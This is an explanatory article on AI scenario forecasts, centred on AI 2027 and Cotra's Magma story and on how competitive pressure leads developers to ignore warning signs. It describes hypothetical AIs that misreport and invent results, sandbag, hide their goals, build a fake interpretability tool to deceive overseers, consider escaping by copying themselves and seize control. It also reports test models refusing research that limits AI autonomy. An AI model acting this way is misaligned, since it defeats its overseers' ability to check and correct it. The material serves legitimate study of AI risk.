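# Competitive pressure and ignored warning signs in scenario forecasts of advanced AI

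## What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a concrete, dated story about how the development of artificial intelligence (AI) might go, which its writers present as plausible or likely. The characters are mostly companies and governments, and the story moves forward by months or years. For example, a company finishes training a new system, a foreign rival draws closer, or a president gets a briefing. Since 2021, forecasters and think tanks have published a growing number of these stories. Many center on a developer that sees evidence its best system is unsafe, knows a competitor is close behind, and has to decide whether to stop.

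Such evidence is a *warning sign*, and it is often ambiguous. A *warning shot*, by contrast, is an incident serious and visible enough that it might change what developers or governments do. *Competitive pressure* is the opposing incentive to develop or release faster because a rival will gain otherwise.

### Predictions, possibilities and recommendations

Readers often mistake scenario forecasts for other kinds of writing about the future, and then trust or attack them for the wrong reasons.

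A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, asked a panel how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of past predictions) 70%, and the general public 35%. The answers to such questions depend heavily on how the event is defined. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel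 would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. Anyone can score forecasts like these once the date has passed, but the forecasts don't describe how the event comes about or who decides what along the way.

Some scenarios are offered as likely. The best-known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes its story as a best guess, gives predictive accuracy as its goal and disclaims any recommendation. A detailed story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, acknowledged in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted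 claims, and that its author will certainly get many things wrong. A forecaster who offers such a scenario can reasonably claim only to know of no equally detailed story that is clearly more plausible.

Contrasting scenarios are meant to give officials a range of futures against which to test a policy, not to predict which one will happen. *The future of AI*, by the think tank CFG, offers five scenarios with two endings each, from a plateau in AI progress to runaway acceleration. CFG reduced 25 possible drivers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, it removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race in which AI cannot automate research, and grouped the rest. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by Britain's Government Office for Science, also has five scenarios.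 "Take-Off" includes misaligned systems and a race in which safety loses priority, while in "Slow Burn" AI causes less disruption than people expected. The office gives no likelihood for either, so citing "Take-Off" as the British government's prediction is a misreading.

Finally, a scenario can recommend a policy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, another long story with dated events, which it presents as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040. The two stories are similar in form but open to different criticism. The objection that governments would never act this way is serious for a forecast but weaker for a recommendation. It still has some force against *AI 2040*,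 which also describes its plan as plausible enough to aim for.

### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo had tried the method on his own in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. For *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote as realistic a history of 2022 as he could. He then treated those events as settled and wrote 2023, and so on up to 2026. He complained that authors write most stories backwards, by picking an ending and arranging events to reach it. Writing forwards makes the author ask at every step what would really happen next. Kokotajlo admitted that he often had no good answer and kept an implausible step because he could think of nothing better.

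*AI 2027* was written in the same way, one period after another until it reached an ending, and then the draft was scrapped and started again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play companies, governments or AI systems and decide turn by turn what to do. A related essay, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, adds a second question to "what happens next?". The second question is whether the world is in equilibrium, with every actor already doing whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing. The essay gives an example from the group's own drafting, in which the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers. When they reached that point, they noticed that much of the technology for checking such a deal did not exist yet, so they went back and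 added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

Some of the 2021 story held up very well. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 making models bigger would no longer be fashionable, and that developers would instead make them run longer before answering. That fairly describes the "reasoning" models that companies sold that year. He also predicted that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026, and both he and Collier count that prediction as correct.

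His largest error was about propaganda. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet into hostile territories, with American conservatives and liberals using separate software by 2026. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he remains unsure how large the hidden effects are. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story also got some timing wrong, placing American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 when they came in late 2022.

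Kokotajlo correctly predicted capable AI agents in 2025 but was wrong about how developers would build them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but they used coding, mathematics and web-research tasks. One scenario is weak evidence about scenario forecasting as a method, but his mistaken prediction about propaganda is a reason for caution with race scenarios. It required him to guess how companies and political movements would use a technology, and predicting that someone will ignore a warning requires the same type of guess.

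The published story also stops just before its most dramatic part. Kokotajlo later added a note that his unfinished draft for 2027 contained an *AI takeover*, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. He suspected that many readers who expected slow progress had agreed with the story without seeing where its trends led. Detail can also make readers too confident in a forecast. The AI Futures Project concedes that a story does not show which parts its authors feel sure of, and that people tend to rate an event as more likely once they can picture it.

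### Misalignment and its ambiguous evidence

The danger in most of these stories is *misalignment*, a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and the goals its developer intended. A "goal" here is whatever outcome the system's behaviour steers towards, so a system can have goals without having feelings or being conscious.

A company can build an AI system without choosing its goals, because developers do not write goals into a modern AI model line by line. The model is a vast collection of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. That measure only approximates what the developer wants. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, a company trains a chatbot to maximise user engagement, which it measures by the average length of a conversation. The resulting chatbot stalls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same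 gap in real systems. Training objectives often capture only part of the developer's intention, and safeguards that a developer adds later may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Users can sometimes get around these safeguards just by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

The stalling chatbot is an easy case because the fault is obvious and the company can change the measure. A harder problem is that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. If a developer rewards an AI for honest reports about its own research, a system that aims at high scores will write the same honest reports as a system that aims at honesty, as long as someone checks them. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one, and their behaviour differs only when the checking stops. Researchers call a system *scheming* if it deliberately hides that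 its goals differ from the ones its developer intended and pursues its own goals in secret.

The natural response is to stage a situation in which the AI could gain by misbehaving, and watch what it does. Researchers also do this in Kokotajlo's story. In his version of 2025, they find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button. Nobody is much alarmed, because the AIs refuse to press it in other set-ups, and in others they explain that Islam is true. He concluded that anyone could "cherry-pick evidence to support pretty much any conclusion". Looking back, Collier thinks such arguments were common in the real 2025.

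Another difficulty with real tests is that the AI may recognise them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. When asked to, two models from the developer Anthropic could distinguish these sabotage tests from records of ordinary use. Good conduct in the tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers replaced the sabotage scenarios with routine tasks, the models did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones, so the simulation itself was not what revealed the tests.

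The institute also found that models often refused to help with research that would reduce the autonomy of AI models. This could be an early sign of a system protecting AI independence or harmless caution picked up in training, and the refusals alone don't show which. A model may also behave badly in a test because the scenario is contrived, or behave well because it has recognised the test. A manager who wants to carry on can therefore usually find a defensible interpretation of the evidence that supports doing so.

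### A system that nobody can buy

Many of the events in scenario forecasts take place before any product launch. *External deployment* is the release of a system to customers or the public. *Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of a system, for example for research, before or without releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so the company gains most by using the system to do their jobs. It may also choose not to sell the system, to keep an advantage over competitors.

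An AI system that a company uses only internally can still be dangerous, because it works on unusually sensitive tasks. It may write the code that trains its successor or take over the work of safety researchers, with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than a public version would have. If it is scheming, it can use that position to gain access to computers and other resources while people outside the company do not know it exists.

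Rules for products can fail to address this danger. The AI Futures Project describes a company that uses an AI internally to speed up its research fifty-fold, cannot tell whether the AI is aligned, and has a Chinese competitor two months behind. Strict liability might have stopped some reckless product launches earlier on, but it does little to determine what the company does next. Existing laws may still cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

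### Why two months can seem decisive

That two-month gap is the company's *lead*, which is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next. Forecasters usually measure leads in months. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. CFG counts an American lead over China as narrow if it is under a year, and calls a developer a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead of everyone else.

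Two months would hardly matter in most industries, but they matter in the scenarios because of the *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. Better AI speeds up the research, which yields better AI. The size of the speed-up is a guess. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked a small group of forecasters how likely it was that AI as good as top human researchers would make progress more than three times faster, a fairly modest figure.

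Faster research multiplies a lead. If the leader's AI makes research *s* times faster and a rival reaches the same point *L* months later, the leader has by then made progress that would have taken *s* × *L* months at the old speed. With a threefold speed-up, a two-month lead becomes six months of progress. With the fifty-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's example, it becomes 100 months, or more than eight years, though the rival is still only two months behind on the calendar. If the leader pauses for three months and the rival does not, the rival starts the explosion a month earlier and its lead is multiplied instead. Stix and colleagues call the result a "winner takes all" dynamic.

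The conclusion depends on the numbers used. If experiments or chip supplies hold research back, *s* stays small and a pause sets a company back only a little. Theft can also wipe out a lead that a company has refused to use for safety work. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level. CFG also values a large lead because it gives the front-runner time to work on alignment and makes it easier for governments to step in. A company two months ahead can spend at most two months on alignment before its rival draws level.

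## AI 2027: from the first warning to the vote to continue

The fictional company in *AI 2027* also has a two-month lead when its safety researchers ask it to stop using its best system. It has already had several warnings and carried on after each one. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real developer, and for the same reason they use another invented company, DeepCent, to represent China's strongest AI developers. When they published the story in April 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

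### OpenBrain, DeepCent and the theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain is racing American competitors and China. It plans to win by building AIs that are good at AI research and using them to build better ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. They estimate that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power accounts for the rest. Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, Agent-2 a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, and Agent-4 about 50 by September.

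China starts well behind. It has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, partly because of export controls, and in mid-2026 DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent and builds it a huge data centre at a nuclear power station. Its spies also prepare to steal OpenBrain's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. They expect to manage this only once, since OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model.

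Chinese spies wait for Agent-2 and steal it in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, they copy the model in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer and alerts the company, which tells the White House. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent now has a strong AI researcher, but in August it is still two months behind OpenBrain. AI speeds up DeepCent's research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain.

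The push for security also makes it harder to raise an alarm. The government requires clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety are pushed out in the process for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so in May the British government still doesn't know what the company is using internally.

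### Warnings about Agent-2 and Agent-3

The first serious warning comes a month before the theft. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped from the company, might be able to survive on its own. It could hack into servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and use that base to pursue whatever goals it had. The team doesn't know whether Agent-2 would ever do this.

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 and gives its dangers as the reason. Kokotajlo and colleagues put "responsibly" in ironic quotation marks when they describe this decision, because OpenBrain wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research anyway. The company loses very little by withholding the model, since thousands of copies keep working internally, helping to build Agent-3. The only people who know what the model can do are about 200 employees, 50 officials and the Chinese spies. Just ten of those employees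 work on alignment.

In 2026, OpenBrain had already cited the danger of AI that can automate AI research as a reason to tell the public less. Safety researchers had long considered this the most important dangerous capability, mainly because a developer could use such a system internally and lose track of what was happening.

In April 2027, Agent-3 flatters its users, hides evidence that it has failed at a task, and uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive experimental results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, so Agent-3 has become either more honest or better at lying. The staff struggle to find out which, because people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, but researchers can tell true answers from false ones on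 those tasks and have trained it accordingly.

OpenBrain patches each problem as it turns up, without knowing whether the patch has removed the cause. The company's general attitude is that it takes the concerns seriously and has a team looking into them, that its methods work well enough in practice, and that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying". Nobody at OpenBrain could meet that burden, because researchers have no way to look up an AI's goals, and they disagree about whether their AIs are trying to follow instructions, earn rewards or do something else.

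OpenBrain takes the same attitude to its alignment plan, which is to align Agent-3, verify that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to align the next system. Agent-3 mostly behaves well, but a scheming system would too, so the verification is inconclusive. Most insiders assume that Agent-3's goals are right, since they have no specific evidence otherwise, and the company goes ahead. It does so even though the safety team's methods have failed a test. The team deliberately trained some misaligned models to see whether its methods would correct them, and the worst of these behaved well during training and testing but very differently afterwards.

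The July warning is about people misusing an AI. Rival American companies have released systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. It gives the model to outside evaluators only a week before release. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, which OpenBrain had removed from the original training data, and finds it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design such a weapon. The government believes that if terrorists got hold of the weights, there would be a significant chance of the model destroying civilisation.

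OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini anyway. The model strongly resists *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, so terrorists can get little use out of it while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers. This is reasonable reassurance as long as nobody steals the weights. American officials are satisfied that the weights are now secure, but China stole an earlier OpenBrain model only five months before.

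After each of these warnings, OpenBrain chooses a response that keeps its research running at full speed. The President doesn't hear about the doubts. When he asks in August whether the AIs are on America's side, OpenBrain tells him it has tested them extensively and they are fully obedient, although its April attempt to verify this was inconclusive.

### The evidence against Agent-4

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned, though nobody at OpenBrain knows this. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aimed at honesty, but OpenBrain could check honesty only in a narrow area, and elsewhere claims that merely looked honest earned the same reward as honest ones. Agent-4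 ended up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats OpenBrain's rules much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

Some of the evidence comes from adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but if the model is holding back on purpose, noise can disrupt this and raise its score. Agent-4's scores rise on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. More evidence comes from *probes*, detectors trained to recognise patterns of internal activity associated with bad behaviour. The probes indicate that Agent-4 is often processing ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The worried researchers combine this evidence with the result from the deliberately misaligned models, which suggests that OpenBrain's methods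 couldn't reliably detect or remove any scheming.

Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation. Probes give false alarms. Agent-4's alignment research requires it to deal with deception. Test scores often change for unknown reasons. The experiment with misaligned models shows that scheming would be hard to catch, but not that Agent-4 is scheming. Some colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. This last argument is the weakest, because Agent-4 is far more capable than Agent-3 and OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

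The safety team circulates a memo and, in tense meetings, asks OpenBrain to suspend Agent-4 during further tests. OpenBrain would bring back Agent-3 to design a more transparent replacement, even if it were less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but Agent-4 keeps running. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind, so a unilateral pause could give China the lead and, with it, control over the future.

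Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that such scheming could very plausibly go undetected, since Agent-4 is better than people at the kind of research that would expose it. OpenBrain has stronger evidence in the AI Futures Project's shorter summary of the plot, where researchers discover before the decision that the AI lied to them about research that could expose its misalignment. In the full story, they establish this only if they slow down first.

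### The October meeting

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

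The White House is frightened too, both of misalignment and of job losses, and it worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful and may not share the government's aims. It therefore expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee, on which government representatives and company leaders jointly manage the project. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The administration then announces that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has now established the oversight it needed.

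The worried researchers ask this committee to take Agent-4 out of service inside the company. OpenBrain now does years of research in weeks, which they consider far too fast. Every part of the project relies on Agent-4, which may be misaligned, so they see a serious risk of an AI takeover if the company keeps trusting it.

Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence for misalignment is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and they regard both as extreme and unlikely.

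The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise. Agent-4 would get additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, and OpenBrain would carry on at almost full speed. The researchers had asked for Agent-4 to stop working, and this moderate-sounding plan would keep it running.

Nobody in the meeting can show whether Agent-4 is misaligned, and they disagree about what to do while they don't know. Since April, OpenBrain has responded to this kind of uncertainty by continuing. If the company had to show that a system was safe before relying on it, the same inconclusive evidence would be a reason to stop. Readers can easily condemn the committee because they know something its members don't, which is that Agent-4 is misaligned. Some of the innocent explanations the members are considering are good.

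The argument about China has more obvious gaps. A treaty looks unlikely partly because Washington hasn't seriously tried to get one. China approached American diplomats about arms control in August and got nowhere, when officials in Washington preferred to increase their lead. By October, China is publicly supporting a pause. The researchers' proposal wouldn't stop AI research either. In August, before Agent-4 arrived, OpenBrain's AIs were speeding up its research 25-fold, compared with tenfold at DeepCent. Still, the executives are right that slowing down puts OpenBrain's lead at risk. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain goes back and trains a safer system, and its lead is gone by December.

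The OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision also have a personal interest in it. As the AI Futures Project points out, they would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Some foreign governments and most of the public want a pause, but they have no vote.

### The race ending

In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain rewords its *Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, and the company's leaders are easily persuaded that they have dealt with the risk. But Agent-4 still has the same goals and now hides them more carefully.

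Weaker AIs still catch some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask it to explain itself, it claims that its research is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team becomes more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, adding to the many the company is already ignoring.

Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November and gives it a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and it ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for examining the internal workings of AI models, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is reluctant to investigate further because it decided earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

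China is now three months behind and desperate for a mutual slowdown. Chinese safety researchers have frightened their leader with their own case for misalignment, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty. Most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue. A month earlier they could not stop because the lead was so small, and now they treat a larger lead as a reason to continue, so it is hard to believe that any lead would have changed their minds.

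Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AI tells Chinese leaders the same about the United States. Both countries let their AIs direct the construction of factories and robots on a vast scale. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal under which both countries switch to a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the goals of the AIs that designed it, although it is supposed to serve everyone. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

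### The slowdown ending

The other ending starts from the same memo and meeting, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. At least two members must have voted differently than in the race ending. They do so because of public pressure and their own fear of misalignment, although their evidence is no stronger.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 working at first, under closer supervision. The chief executive's compromise did the same, but this time the company also restricts what Agent-4 can do and investigates it. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can communicate only by writing to each other in English. Weaker AIs read all the messages and look for lies, and the alignment team uses the lies they find to train a lie detector.

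The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people in the secret part of OpenBrain had been working on aligning such advanced systems, so this multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and earlier, and ask each the same questions about its past research. At first the copies claim that the work is too complicated to explain. But the outside experts know the field well enough to ask detailed follow-up questions, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. It turns out that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inside of AI models and was hiding this so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would have been convinced by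 much less.

OpenBrain then reverses a technical decision from March. Earlier models reasoned in a *chain of thought*, written in English that people could read. Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in *neuralese*, passing long lists of numbers back to themselves instead of words. These lists can carry over a thousand times more information than words, but people can't read them. The replacement, Safer-1, has to think in English again. OpenBrain avoids training the model to make its thoughts look good, since that could teach it to disguise them. It also has other software reword the thoughts so that any hidden messages are likely to get lost.

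Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. It is still misaligned, because its training is mostly the same as Agent-4's. But researchers can see it plotting and can see what sort of wrong goals it has. They try many training methods and check the thoughts each one produces against the Spec, until they arrive at Safer-2, which has the right goals. Safer-2 helps them build Safer-3, which helps build the superintelligent Safer-4 by April 2028.

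Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. They say their story would then be importantly different and more optimistic, because people would notice misalignment much more easily. A company can choose to keep its AIs' reasoning readable without waiting for a vote.

To make up for the lost lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him power over private industry for national defence. He closes the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's. The leaders of the other companies join an enlarged Oversight Committee, which must approve every change to the Spec. Its members can read records of everything anyone asks the most advanced AIs, so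 that nobody can secretly use the AIs to plot against the others.

Even in this ending the race goes on, and people ignore more warnings because of it. China again asks for a mutual slowdown in December 2027, again without success. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own AI has the same problem, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government orders the company to adopt an alignment method that is supposed to be quick, and the method fails. OpenBrain's own researchers can't be sure about Safer-4 either, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Almost exactly the same decision leads to catastrophe in the race ending, but it turns out well here because Safer-4 really is aligned.

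China's AI secretly tells Safer-4 that it is misaligned and would betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs strike a deal, and Safer-4 reports it truthfully to the White House. Officially, the two countries have signed a peace treaty that a new joint AI will enforce. Poverty and many diseases disappear over the following years, and around 2030 an AI-assisted coup brings down the Chinese government. Humans stay in control, but only a few of them. The AI Futures Project labels this part of its summary "OpenBrain Committee takeover". In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee would eventually return power to democratic institutions or keep it permanently.

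### How far the slowdown ending depends on luck

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending needs luck. They describe it as their best guess at how people might muddle through, with rude awakenings, a great deal of technical work and decent people winning power struggles, and they think its technical assumptions are optimistic. They wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point but asked what would most likely keep humans in control, which is closer to the backwards method that Kokotajlo had complained about in 2021. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence of what would have to go right than of what would happen after a vote to slow down.

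The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Max Harms, giving his own views in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), finds only the race ending realistic. He writes that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and is an "exercise in hope". He thinks Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, seen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped by copying itself elsewhere before the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered an escape and judged it possible but less likely, because someone would eventually notice and Agent-4 would lose the trust it depended on. Their reasoning is sound if Agent-4 expects to stay trusted. But after the leak, Agent-4 would see a real chance of a shutdown, which makes Harms's argument the stronger one.

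Harms also doubts that political leaders would take misalignment so seriously. He expects people who are used to managing other people to ask for better oversight, when solving the problem would take a different kind of AI. He thinks a country that stopped and went back to an older model would soon be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, people who wanted to continue would take the models abroad. In his view, only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and it would be extremely hard to achieve.

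His technical objection concerns how OpenBrain finds Safer-2. Its researchers avoid rewarding the model for nice-looking thoughts, but they train many models and keep the ones that seem safe. If they select hard enough, they may get a model that is good at seeming safe, even though nobody trained it to pretend. AI 2027 assumes this doesn't happen, a large assumption because every later system depends on Safer-2.

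Harms finds the ignored warnings in the race ending entirely believable. He expects plenty of alarms, all so ambiguous that powerful people learn to disregard them, and he calls the passage about the pile of memos "spot-on". His agreement carries some weight because he disputes many other details, including the claim that one American company would be months ahead of the rest. But he already shared the authors' fear of AI takeover, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation that executives would behave this way.

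Kokotajlo and colleagues warn twice in their appendices that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they reject many of the other choices in both endings. They included the warning partly because they believe real companies, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something similar, and they invited those companies to publish their own scenarios.

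*AI 2027* said that recommendations would follow, and that they would look quite different from its slowdown ending, in which the President closes OpenBrain's rivals and puts a small committee in charge of the only American project left. When the same group published *AI 2040*, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to force AI companies to be more transparent and to spread power across more companies and countries.

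## Three stories in which the developer trains the warning away

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away but Agent-4's goals stay the same. The researcher Ajeya Cotra explained how this could happen three years before *AI 2027* was published. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she tells the story of an invented company, Magma, and its AI system, Alex. Two works from 2025 also follow one company and one dangerous system: Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, published that February, and the middle part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

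### What Cotra assumes about Magma

Cotra makes three assumptions. First, Magma races forward, training the most powerful system it can and not pausing before its systems could defeat humanity if they wanted to. Second, the usual training recipe keeps working as Magma scales it up. This recipe trains one large neural network on many kinds of hard task and rewards results that get good ratings from people or automatic scoring. Third, Magma makes what Cotra calls a "naive safety effort". It works hard to make Alex behave well from day to day but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

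She adopted the assumptions about racing and safety to see what would happen if nobody did anything special, rather than because she believed them. Conversations about AI takeover had kept turning into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs. She concluded that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. She was, however, less hopeful than many safety researchers that companies would slow down once their systems became dangerous. She expected that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first.

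Magma's staff train Alex carefully, rewarding helpful and ethical behaviour and penalising lies and harm. When they find a fault, they write new training tasks that tempt Alex to repeat it, penalise Alex if it does, and then test it on temptations it hasn't seen before. Cotra expects Alex to end up passing every safety test Magma has. Companies were already improving their products in roughly this way in 2022, and the method fixes the faults that make a system hard to sell, such as making prejudiced remarks or suddenly deleting a customer's code. A company that cared about safety in general, but didn't worry about takeover in particular, could release Alex in good faith.

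Competitive pressure mainly threatens precautions that take time and that no customer would miss. It barely threatens this everyday safety work, because Magma needs that work to sell Alex.

### How correction can teach a system to wait

Alex has to understand AI training very well, because Magma wants it to automate research, including AI research. Alex also learns what people tend to reward. Cotra compares it to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Human judges make mistakes, so on some tasks a false answer scores higher than a true one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Alex scores best overall by doing whatever looks good to the judges, which usually means behaving well and sometimes means deceiving them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

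Suppose Alex misjudges its chances and Magma catches it bypassing the company's security. The easiest response is to penalise that action heavily, search the records for similar behaviour and penalise that too, and train Alex on invented situations in which it might do the same again. Detectable misbehaviour then becomes much rarer. But Magma has penalised only what it could detect, so Alex now scores best by avoiding anything that people might discover in time to punish.

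Suppose two systems each do 100 tasks and earn one point for each task they finish. On ten of the tasks, a system can earn an extra point by breaking a rule. The honest system never breaks the rule and scores 100, while the other breaks it all ten times and scores 110. The company finds out, starts checking all ten tasks, and takes off 20 points for each breach. The second system now does best by following the rule whenever it expects a check, so it also scores 100. The company sees two identical records, and more training on the same tasks gives neither system an advantage.

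They still differ in what they would do without a check. Suppose the patient system estimates a probability *p* that the company will catch a breach. On average, breaking the rule gains it 1 − *p* points and loses it 20*p*, so it breaks the rule whenever *p* is below 1/21, or about 5%. If the company raises the penalty to 200 points, the threshold drops to 1/201, or about 0.5%. The system then breaks the rule only when it is less likely to be caught, but it still has no objection to breaking it.

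If the company forgets to check one of the ten tasks and the system knows it, the patient system scores 101 and the honest one 100, so training favours the patient one. Cotra likewise argues that honesty can at best score as well for Alex as playing the training game, and only if training never includes a situation in which Alex could see that deception would score higher.

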